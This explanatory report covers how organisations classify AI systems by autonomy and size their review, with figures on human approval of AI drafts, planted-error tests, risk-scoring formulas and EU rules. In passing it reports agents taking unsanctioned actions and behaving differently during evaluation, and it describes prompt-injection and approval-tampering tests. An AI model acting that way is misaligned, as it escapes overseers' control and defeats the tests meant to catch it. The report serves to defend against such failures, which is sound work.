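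Other studies found much less harm. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment with nearly 800 participants, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. When the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, physicians' accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made errors by adopting wrong AI output in only 12 observations (0.2%).

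The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. If 1 in 500 of the shop's drafts is harmful, staff who approve every draft unread will also make a harmful decision only 0.2% of the time. The shop needs to know what share of the harmful drafts its staff stop.

The same caution applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. But they changed their judgement to match the AI's only 67 times in all, so more than half of those changes were mistakes. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them more severe.

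Two of the experiments suggest ways to improve approval. In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The shop could therefore show staff the order and the customer's complaint, ask whether a refund is due, and only then show them the draft.

The other is a warning on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small, but a coloured light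 is inexpensive to add.

### What a flat revert rate can miss

The strongest evidence that people can approve more AI work without obvious damage comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that aimed to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, while the share of changes that reversed earlier ones (reverts) had declined slightly.

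Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

It may be partly true that the lost human review was doing little, since the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, but the revert share is too coarse a measure to settle this. It misses faults that nobody has noticed and faults that a developer repairs with a new change. He et al. say that it also misses incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that growing volume dilutes it. They looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found none, although they had only rough data for linking a fix to its cause. They conclude that quality didn't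 suddenly drop, but can't rule out problems that develop more slowly.

The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but human review has declined more widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes.

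The shop has no good equivalent of the revert rate. Customers who receive too much money may not complain, and if the shop sends a person's address to a stranger, it won't hear from that person until something goes wrong.

### Two staff and 1,000 drafts

Suppose two staff members check version B's 1,000 drafts a day. If each works eight hours without a break, they have 57.6 seconds per draft to read the customer's email, look at the order, read the draft and decide. A refusal that takes five minutes to deal with uses up the time for about five drafts.

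Now suppose 1 draft in 500 is harmful, or two a day, and staff catch 70% of them. On average, 0.6 harmful drafts a day get through. The shop answers emails seven days a week, so that is about four a week and 219 a year. The number that get through depends heavily on the catch rate.

| Share of harmful drafts caught | Getting through per day | Getting through per week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
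| 70% | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 1.7 | 12.1 |

These figures are all averages for ordinary mistakes. An attacker who finds a draft that staff tend to approve can send the same email again.

More time would help, but it's expensive. If a proper check takes two minutes, 1,000 drafts a day need more than 33 hours of work, or just over four people. The shop could instead divide its review time unevenly among the drafts. If 100 of them include a refund, staff can spend four minutes on each of these and still have about 37 seconds for each of the other 900.

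### Testing approval with planted errors

The shop can't learn its catch rate from ordinary records. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, and both are useful warning signs. An approval three seconds after a long draft appears means nobody read it. But staff who caught every bad draft would refuse only two of the shop's 1,000 drafts a day, so an approval rate of 99.8% could mean excellent checking or almost none.

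Planting known bad drafts gives a much better answer. The test takes six steps:

1. Write 50 bad drafts, ten for each of five kinds of harm. These might be another customer's details, an undeserved refund, a promise the returns policy doesn't allow, a link to an unknown site, and a reply that obeys a hidden instruction.
2. Attach each one to an email from an invented customer, so that no real customer goes without an answer.
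3. Set the software to discard these drafts even if staff approve them, and check this with a harmless one first.
4. Add five a day to the normal queue for ten days, at different times, including the last hour of a shift.
5. Record which ones staff refuse, how long each decision takes and how many good drafts they refuse.
6. Work out the catch rate overall, for each kind of harm and for each part of the shift.

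Staff should know that the shop runs such tests, but not when. The shop shouldn't punish staff for misses, or they will protect themselves by refusing anything unusual. The number of good drafts refused also matters, because someone who refuses every draft will catch all the bad ones.

Suppose staff catch 35 of the 50, or 70%. With so few drafts, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. The breakdown may be more useful than the total. If staff caught 10, 10, 9, 6 and 0 drafts of the five kinds, the approval step gives no visible protection against the last kind, and an attacker could use only that kind.

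The test probably makes staff look slightly better at catching harmful drafts than they are. Adding five planted drafts a day to two real ones makes harmful drafts more than three times as common as usual, which may keep people alert. Planted errors also tend to be kinds that someone has already thought of, which may make them easier to catch.

### When a poor result means treating the system as agentic

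The shop should set its pass mark before the test, based on how much harm it can accept. If 14 harmful drafts reach the queue each week and the shop can accept missing one, staff have to catch 13, or about 93%. Even catching all of 50 planted drafts would only just demonstrate that rate. A shop that wants more certainty has to plant more drafts or reduce the number of harmful ones that reach the queue.

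If the result is below the pass mark, the shop should treat version B as agentic and give it the review that version C would get, until a new test shows that approval works. It should do the same if a condition for valid approval isn't met, for instance if staff can't see who will receive a refund. A catch rate below 50% should count as a failure whatever the pass mark, because staff are then letting most harmful drafts through.

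Human approval can fail for just one kind of action. If staff catch nearly all bad refunds but few bad replies, the refunds can remain assistive, but the replies count as agentic, and so does the system as a whole.

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail. For the shop, downgrading would mean removing the refund tool from version B and having staff make refunds themselves in the payment system. The shop could also add an automated check, shorten shifts or redesign the screen, then repeat the test.

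Sometimes it is better to drop an approval step if nobody really checks what they approve. If the two staff no longer had to confirm the 900 replies without refunds, they would have more than nine minutes for each of the 100 replies with a refund. The system would then be openly agentic, and the shop would need other protection against bad replies.

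## Weighing the consequences alongside the class

If the shop stops confirming the 900 daily replies that involve no refund, its system becomes agentic. How much this matters depends on how much harm a bad reply can do. An apology sent to the wrong customer does very little harm, while a reply that reveals somebody's address could put that person in danger. The class is the same either way, so a reviewer has to weigh the consequences separately.

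### The argument that class drives risk

The usual case for reviewing agentic systems more deeply than advisory ones goes like this:

1. Every AI system sometimes produces a wrong or manipulated output.
2. People who have to approve an output, or carry it out themselves, stop some of the bad ones.
3. An agentic system lets at least some outputs take effect without that check.
4. If everything else is equal, more of its bad outputs therefore take effect.
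5. An organisation should look harder at systems from which it expects more harm.
6. Depth of review should therefore rise with the class.

Bad outputs seem unavoidable, since some attacks in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against every model. People stop some bad outputs, but perhaps very few, since the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that everything else is equal, which is rarely true.

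A simple formula separates the factors:

expected harm per day = outputs per day × share that are bad × share of bad outputs that take effect × harm from each

The class mainly affects the share of harmful outputs that take effect. If the shop's staff catch 70% of harmful drafts, moving from version B to version C multiplies the expected harm by about 3.3. The multiplier is 20 if they catch 95%, and only about 1.2 if they catch 13.6%. The harm from each bad output varies far more than these multipliers do. A wrong delivery date might cost the shop £5 in goodwill, whereas a wrong drug dose can kill someone.

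NVIDIA objects to treating autonomy as a measure of risk at all, because it thinks the danger comes mostly from the tools a system can use. It considers a tool potentially sensitive if the tool takes actions for a user that need the user's authorisation, or if it changes something physical. Its examples include completing a purchase and setting a thermostat.

This objection is about path freedom, not the authority to act, but it also applies to the three classes. An agentic system that can only adjust the heating in a meeting room needs less attention than an assistive one that prepares bank transfers.

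The objection doesn't justify ignoring autonomy. Although autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm a system could cause, it is a good guide to how much work a review will take. More autonomous systems are harder to predict, so a reviewer is more likely to miss a way for a hostile email to trigger a payment. NVIDIA recommends stronger controls at higher levels of autonomy, adjusted for the sensitivity of the tools.

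### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents offers some evidence on how closely risk and autonomy are related. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

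| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Building hidden code to steal the keys that programs use to log in | 8.0 | 6.0 |

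The health checks and the chemical containers are nearly opposite in autonomy and risk, so a reviewer who ranked them by autonomy alone would get the order of risk wrong. Few groups of actions scored high on both autonomy and risk, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest, including attempts to steal data, were security tests.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The shop's version C does that 1,000 times a day, so it would match the sample's total of irreversible calls in about eight days. An average across all agents is therefore a poor guide to risk for an organisation whose own system mostly takes irreversible actions.

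The scores warrant some caution because Claude produced them using its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. The company also can't tell whether an action was real or simulated, which may explain why trading cryptocurrency scored only 2.2.

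Other limits probably make agents look safer than they are. Claude scored each call on its own, so an agent that changed a supplier's bank details and later prepared a payment would appear to have taken two ordinary steps. Anthropic also left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, which likely excludes unusual, dangerous deployments. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and undo most work.

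The risk score also measures the consequences of a mistake, not how likely a person is to miss it. The study therefore supports NVIDIA's point that autonomy and stakes are separate, but it doesn't test whether removing an approval step lets more mistakes through.

### When advice does the harm

Misinformation, the main danger that NVIDIA sees in a system without sensitive tools, sounds mild, but people act on what they read.

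In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and then applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

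The chatbot was purely advisory in this case. The customer carried out every action but had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. An advisory system leaves the action to a person, which offers protection only if that person is in a position to notice a mistake.

The sum was small, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. However, a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 1,000 customers had each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have totaled C$650,880.

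Medical advice from an AI system can deserve the deepest review even when it is very good. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

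The AI in this trial did more than advise, because its risk score, from 1 to 10, determined how many radiologists read each scan. Under a rule that people had approved in advance, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. A radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back.

Most of the time saved comes from this rule. If a tenth of the scans score 10, 1,000 scans need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%. The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload.

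Under the classification procedure, the AI is advisory about cancer but agentic about second readings, because nobody approves its decision to skip one. This is similar to the benefits office's urgency score, but milder because every scan is still read. A hospital that recorded the product only as "decision support" would overlook its agentic role.

Either way, the consequences justify a very deep review. If the AI consistently gave low scores to one kind of tumour, the mistake would affect every woman who had it, and might go unnoticed until the cancers caused symptoms months or years later. But refusing to use the system has consequences too, because the trial's figures imply that for every 1,000 cancers, screening with AI would find 67 more. A trial of this size is a good example of a deep review, and this one gave the hospitals a reason to go ahead.

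### Scoring the consequences

A reviewer can score consequences by asking four questions about each way an action could go wrong. The answers should describe the worst realistic error, because scoring the average error may miss a rare disaster. The cut-offs below are examples for an organisation to adapt.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is it for the person or organisation it harms most? | Annoyance or a small loss | A loss or breach of privacy they would take seriously | Death, serious injury or a loss they may not recover from |
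| How many does it affect before someone stops it? | Up to 10 | 11 to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, within a day and cheaply | Partly, or slowly | No |
| How soon would the organisation notice? | Within an hour | Within a week | Later, or only if a victim complains |

Severity sets the starting level. If at least two of the other three answers are "high", the level goes up by one. Adding the scores instead could let three mild answers cancel out a fatal one.

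Reviewers often forget to consider how long an error takes to detect, although this can matter as much as the error rate. If version C sends ten wrong replies a day and someone notices after a day, ten customers have a wrong answer. If the shop finds the problem in a quarterly audit, about 900 do.

For version C, the results might be as follows.

| What goes wrong | Severity | Number affected | Reversibility | Detection | Result |
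|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery dates | Low | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A customer's address goes to a stranger | Medium | Low | High | High | High |
| An attacker finds a way to trigger refunds, with no daily cap | High | Low | Medium | High | High |
| The same attack, with a daily cap of £2,000 | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

The last two rows differ only in whether the payment software is set to cap daily refunds. Without a cap, 1,000 refunds of £100 could cost £100,000 in a day, which might close a small shop. A daily cap of £2,000 stops the payments after 20 such refunds and cuts the loss on the worst day by 98%, though the system is just as agentic as before.

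A daily cap limits the loss for one day only. If nobody checks for 30 days, an attacker who reaches the cap every day takes £60,000. The software should therefore alert someone whenever the total reaches the cap. The cap can also affect honest customers. If 100 of them a day are due refunds averaging £30, the shop needs to pay out £3,000 a day, and staff would have to handle the £1,000 above the £2,000 cap.

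The system's overall score is the highest result in the last column, so the address keeps version C at "high" even after the shop adds the cap. Restricting the look-up tool to the sender's own orders would fix that.

### The TrustX framework

Several groups have published more detailed frameworks. One of them, TrustX, from Liu and colleagues, scores a system from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions. The scores below are for version C without the restriction on look-ups, assuming it keeps no memory between emails.

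| Dimension | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody oversees the system in real time | 3 |
| Decision scope | Each decision concerns one email | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Later steps in a run build on earlier ones | 2 |
| Action authority | It can pay refunds | 3 |
| System reach | It uses an outside company's website | 3 |
| Blast radius | It deals with the public | 3 |
| Persistence | It keeps no memory | 1 |
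| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a reply | 3 |
| Control authority | It directs no other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | It reads customers' names and addresses | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | It does not combine data across customers | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Data can leave by email or in a carrier search | 3 |

The scores total 26 and average about 2.17. Tier 3, the highest, applies if any dimension scores 3 or if the system is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy. Version C has six scores of 3, so it would stay in Tier 3 even if the shop lowered five of them.

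Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach and argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example decision support system averages only 1.42, but it falls in Tier 3 because some systems of this type use regulated medical or financial data, which scores 3 for sensitivity. A system that only gives advice can therefore get the deepest review under this framework.

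The drawback is that nearly every system ends up in Tier 2 or Tier 3. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible combinations of scores, one gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2 and the other 527,345 (99.2%) give Tier 3. Real systems aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the paper's seven example types is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2. The shop's version A would be in Tier 3 if the assessor scored its searches of the carrier's website as access to a third party's system.

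The average also has no effect on a system's tier. Liu and colleagues use an average of 1.5 as the threshold between low and medium risk, but a system with no score above 1 always averages exactly 1, and any system with a 2 is already in Tier 2. The average is still useful for comparing systems within a tier, where it would show that version A is milder than version C.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find the framework too restrictive, but argue that early warnings lead to better safeguards and more durable products. That may be true for a company with three AI systems, but a company with 300 can't use a tier that holds most of them to decide which to examine first. The twelve questions may be more valuable than the tier, because they prompt an assessor to think about things like memory and control over other agents.

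### A materiality formula from banking

Banks already rank their statistical models by materiality, meaning how much damage an error could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, extend this practice to AI agents with a formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of the worst incorrect or manipulated output, from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write to a trading system without confirmation scores 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

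T measures the tools. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. T is capped at 20, so a harmless agent with dozens of read-only tools doesn't rise to the top of the list.

Version C's tools give the following total:

- read email and look up order: 0.5 each
- search the carrier's website: 1
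- draft reply: 2.5
- send reply and issue refund: 5 each

This makes T = 14.5. Nobody reviews version C's individual actions, so A = 5. If the assessor chooses an impact of 6, then R = 0.6 × (6 × 5) + 0.4 × 14.5 = 18 + 5.8 = 23.8.

The maximum score is 38. Scores of 28.5 or more fall in Tier 1, scores from 15.2 up to 28.5 in Tier 2, and lower scores in Tier 3. Version C is therefore in Tier 2. Tier 1 is the highest tier on this scale, the reverse of the TrustX numbering, so a record marked only "Tier 1" could mean the highest or the lowest tier.

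Version B has the same tools and possible impact, but staff approve every action, so A = 1. Its score is 0.6 × 6 + 5.8 = 9.4, which puts it in the lowest tier.

The formula has a serious weakness, because it always puts a system whose every action needs approval in the lowest tier, even if the system prepares a bank's largest transfers. With A = 1, the highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, below the 15.2 needed for Tier 2. This is hard to defend unless approval nearly always works, and most testers in the experiments approved a dangerous command. A bank that uses the formula could set A according to how well approval performs in a planted-error test, instead of whether an approval step exists.

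Another strength of the formula is that, unlike the TrustX tiers, it responds to a change in the stakes. If the daily refund cap led the assessor to lower the impact from 6 to 4, version C's score would fall from 23.8 to 17.8. Version C would remain in Tier 2, but lower on the list.

### Objections to scoring

Multiplying scores like these has no sound mathematical basis. The numbers on the impact scale put outcomes in order, but nobody has established that a 10 is twice as bad as a 5. Suppose two agents have the same tools, but one scores 10 for impact and 2 for autonomy, while the other scores 5 on both. Their products are 20 and 25, so the second ranks higher. If the scale's designers had labelled the top impact level 15 instead of 10, the products would be 30 and 25, and the ranking would flip even though the order of the impact levels would be the same.

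Assessors may also disagree. One who thinks mainly of £100 refunds might give version C an impact of 3, while another who thinks of the leaked address might choose 8.

| Impact score | R for version C | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8 | 3 (lowest) |
| 6 | 23.8 | 2 |
| 8 | 29.8 | 1 (highest) |

Either person could defend their choice, and between them they can put the system in any of the three tiers. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner set the impact and the chief risk officer countersign it. This brings in a second opinion, but the risk officer starts from the owner's number. It would be better for the two to agree on which error they are scoring, score it separately and then compare.

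Liu and colleagues list subjectivity as one of the TrustX framework's main limitations, and their own examples illustrate it. Under the rubric, a system that can carry out full transactions scores 3 for action authority, but they give their example transaction agent a 1. This puts the agent in Tier 2, below their example decision support system, which only gives advice. A score of 3 would put it in Tier 3.

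The most important objection is that nobody has shown that either set of tiers predicts incidents. Liu and colleagues applied theirs to typical profiles they made up for illustration. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 imaginary agents with synthetic data to test how a failure spreads between agents. They did not test whether high-scoring agents fail more often or do more damage.

An organisation could start collecting the missing evidence by recording each incident, its cost and the system's score at the time. The results would be hard to interpret, though. If the highest-scoring systems get the most review and have few incidents, the scores may have been wrong or the review may have worked. Recording near misses as well would help to distinguish these two explanations, because near misses show what the safeguards had to stop.

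Scoring can still be useful despite these weaknesses, because a score with written reasons gives colleagues something specific to dispute. Scores are much less suitable as precise measurements, so no decision should depend on a difference between 28.4 and 28.6.

### Laws that sort by purpose

Lawmakers often take a different approach and sort AI systems by what they are for. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. A system can count as high-risk by either of two routes. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU product law. Or its intended use may appear in a list called Annex III, which covers eight areas:

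- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within these areas count. For example, CV-sorting software for recruitment is on the list even if a recruiter makes every decision. Customer service is not listed, so the shop's version C is not high-risk under Annex III, although it can pay out money by itself. The Act's separate transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, may still require the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine.

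The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it has no effect on whether the system's purpose is on the list. Human oversight is one of the law's requirements for systems that are already high-risk. This is almost the opposite of the banking formula, which guarantees a system the lowest tier if a person approves its every action.

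Article 6(3) of the Act does provide exceptions for systems that don't materially influence a decision. A system on the list can escape the high-risk category if its developer shows that it is intended to do one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
2. Improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a finished text.
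3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. Prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders may qualify, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". A benefits office's system can count as preparatory if it finds the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome for a particular applicant. Any system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or health, is excluded from all the exceptions. Adding a person to approve the results is not enough to make a system qualify.

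Autonomy matters in one part of the draft, which treats components that work together towards a listed purpose as a single system. This rule specifically includes agentic systems that coordinate linked actions. A developer therefore can't split a recruitment agent into a file sorter, a summariser and a ranker and claim an exception for each. The reasoning is similar to the argument for classifying a whole system by its most powerful action.

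These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Under amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

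Sorting systems by purpose protects people whom an autonomy scale can overlook, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects on a model's advice. But it can miss damage that has little to do with a system's purpose. For example, an agent that tidies files might delete a company's records, and its purpose may not be on any list. An organisation needs to check both the legal category and the class, and a low result on one doesn't cancel a high result on the other.

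In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scheme for sorting software that is itself a medical device into categories from I (lowest) to IV (highest). The category depends on both the seriousness of the patient's condition and the part the software's output plays in care.

| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
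|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software that scores mammograms would fit the middle column, driving care, because that column includes sorting patients by urgency and spotting early signs of disease. If a regulator considered the condition critical, the software would be in category III, above software that treats a minor complaint on its own.

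The columns measure how much a decision depends on the output, not who carries it out, so they only loosely resemble the advisory, assistive and agentic classes. Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan and only displays its answer is advisory, yet it falls in category IV. Organisations outside medicine could build a similar grid, with their consequence scores down the side and the three classes across the top.

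## Setting the depth of review

A grid of consequences against classes can serve as a review plan if each cell lists what a system needs before release and while it runs. A system's class shows which safeguard, such as a person's judgement or a spending limit, could prevent a bad output from causing harm. Reviewers should spend most of their time testing that safeguard.

### A review table

Each cell below adds to the cells on its left, so a high-consequence system needs everything in its row. The quantities are examples for an organisation to adapt.

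| Class | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Evidence: workflow map and named owner. Tests: 50 real questions with known answers. Sign-off: owner. Monitoring: users' complaints. Stop if: an answer could cause more than a small loss. | Evidence: a statement of who may use the advice, and for what. Tests: 300 questions, some of them misleading. Sign-off: head of department. Monitoring: monthly sample of answers. Stop if: errors exceed the agreed rate. | Evidence: a trial with the people who will use the advice. Tests: accuracy for each group it affects; whether users spot wrong advice. Sign-off: senior executive and outside expert. Monitoring: what happens to the people affected. Stop if: users act on a seriously wrong answer. |
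| Assistive | Evidence: workflow map, named owner and proof that software enforces approval. Tests: a proposed action left overnight. Sign-off: owner. Monitoring: refusal rate and time per decision. Stop if: any action takes effect without approval. | Evidence: approvers' workload. Tests: 50 planted errors; changing an action after approval. Sign-off: head of department and security reviewer. Monitoring: planted errors every quarter. Stop if: the catch rate falls below the pass mark. | Evidence: approvers' qualifications for the decision. Tests: 200 planted errors of the most serious kinds. Sign-off: senior executive. Monitoring: a second person checks a daily sample. Stop if: a seriously harmful action gets through. |
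| Agentic | Evidence: workflow map, named owner, permissions and enforced limits. Tests: exceeding each limit; injection at each entry point; the stop switch. Sign-off: owner and security reviewer. Monitoring: weekly reading of logs. Stop if: the system does anything outside its limits. | Evidence: taint tracing, or a design that keeps untrusted content from sensitive tools. Tests: 100 injection attempts at each entry point; recovery from a bad action. Sign-off: head of department. Monitoring: automatic alerts and a daily sample. Stop if: an injected instruction triggers a consequential action. | Evidence: results of a pilot with less authority. Tests: attacks by outside testers; a shutdown drill at a busy time. Sign-off: senior executive. Monitoring: a named person on duty who can stop the system. Stop if: logs go missing, or nobody can explain a consequential action. |

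More senior people sign off on higher-stakes systems, partly because the team that built a system usually has a launch date to meet. Sign-off alone doesn't assign every job, and in May 2026 the UK's NCSC advised organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. In a small company one person may do several of these jobs, but the review file should still name someone for each.

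The reviewer should write down the stop conditions before running any tests. A team that sees the results first can usually find a reason to accept a catch rate of 80%.

### What each class adds to the review

For an advisory system, the main questions are whether its answers are right and what people will do with them. *For AI Developers* describes a fact-checking system built by staff at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Its six agents break a text into claims, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and judge the evidence. The system can't change any records, so it is advisory as long as its searches carry no private data.

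The assessment lists 35 risks and scores each one by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. Only the six risks that score above 9 are considered for specific controls. Four of them involve prompt injection, and the other two are invented facts and unreliable websites. All six could lead the system to call a false claim true, so the review concentrates on the quality of the verdict.

The assessment also shows why the review file should record the intended users. The risk of unqualified medical, financial or legal advice scored only 2 × 3 = 6, partly because the tool is for internal use. If GovTech opened the tool to the public, that risk could exceed the threshold without any change to the software.

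An assistive system needs all this and a test of the approval step, which has two parts, the first being the software. AWS emphasises robust approval workflows at its second scope, along with secure communication between the agent and the person who decides. An attacker who can alter a request after approval doesn't have to deceive that person. A tester can approve an £8 refund, change the stored amount to £80 before payment, and check that the software rejects the altered request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

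The reviewer tests the other part, the person, by planting errors and measuring how many bad actions that person stops. This takes more of the reviewer's time than the software test, but inspecting the screen cannot replace it.

At least some of an agentic system's actions involve no person whom the reviewer could test, so the reviewer has to examine everything that limits those actions, starting with permissions. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges properly, and the system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises the component can then use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and can move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A reviewer can test for this by withdrawing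 a permission while the system is running. If the next call still succeeds, the system is relying on an earlier permission check.

Logs matter more for agentic systems than for the other classes because they may be the only account of what happened. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to their own logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

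The last part of the agentic review covers shutdown and recovery. AWS shifts its emphasis to continuous monitoring and shut-off switches at scope 3, and to automatic containment at scope 4, where systems start work on their own. Part of the review therefore has to continue after release.

Test results are also harder to trust for agents. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that gaps in existing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate their security reliably. This is a good reason to rely more on enforced limits than on a clean test report. It also helps to make some tests look like ordinary work and to compare the results with logs from live use.

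### Advice from national cyber agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published the joint guidance on 1 May with five other agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their main advice is stricter than the table above. They say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give it broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

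Taken literally, this advice rules out the medium and high cells of the agentic row. Yet the same guidance recommends controls for higher stakes, such as approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. These recommendations are consistent if an organisation starts with low-risk work. The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which a system gains access and autonomy gradually and loses them after failures. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

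Version C of the shop's system would be a poor first project by this standard because it handles money and personal details. The shop could begin with an agent that answers only questions about opening hours.

The NCSC, one of the six, issued its interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. As Turner reports, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk to accept. It should then write down what the agent may do, which "red lines" the agent must not cross and when it should stop to ask. On long tasks, software may compress earlier text to fit the model's limits and lose a constraint, so critical instructions may need repeating, and the NCSC warns against relying on instructions alone.

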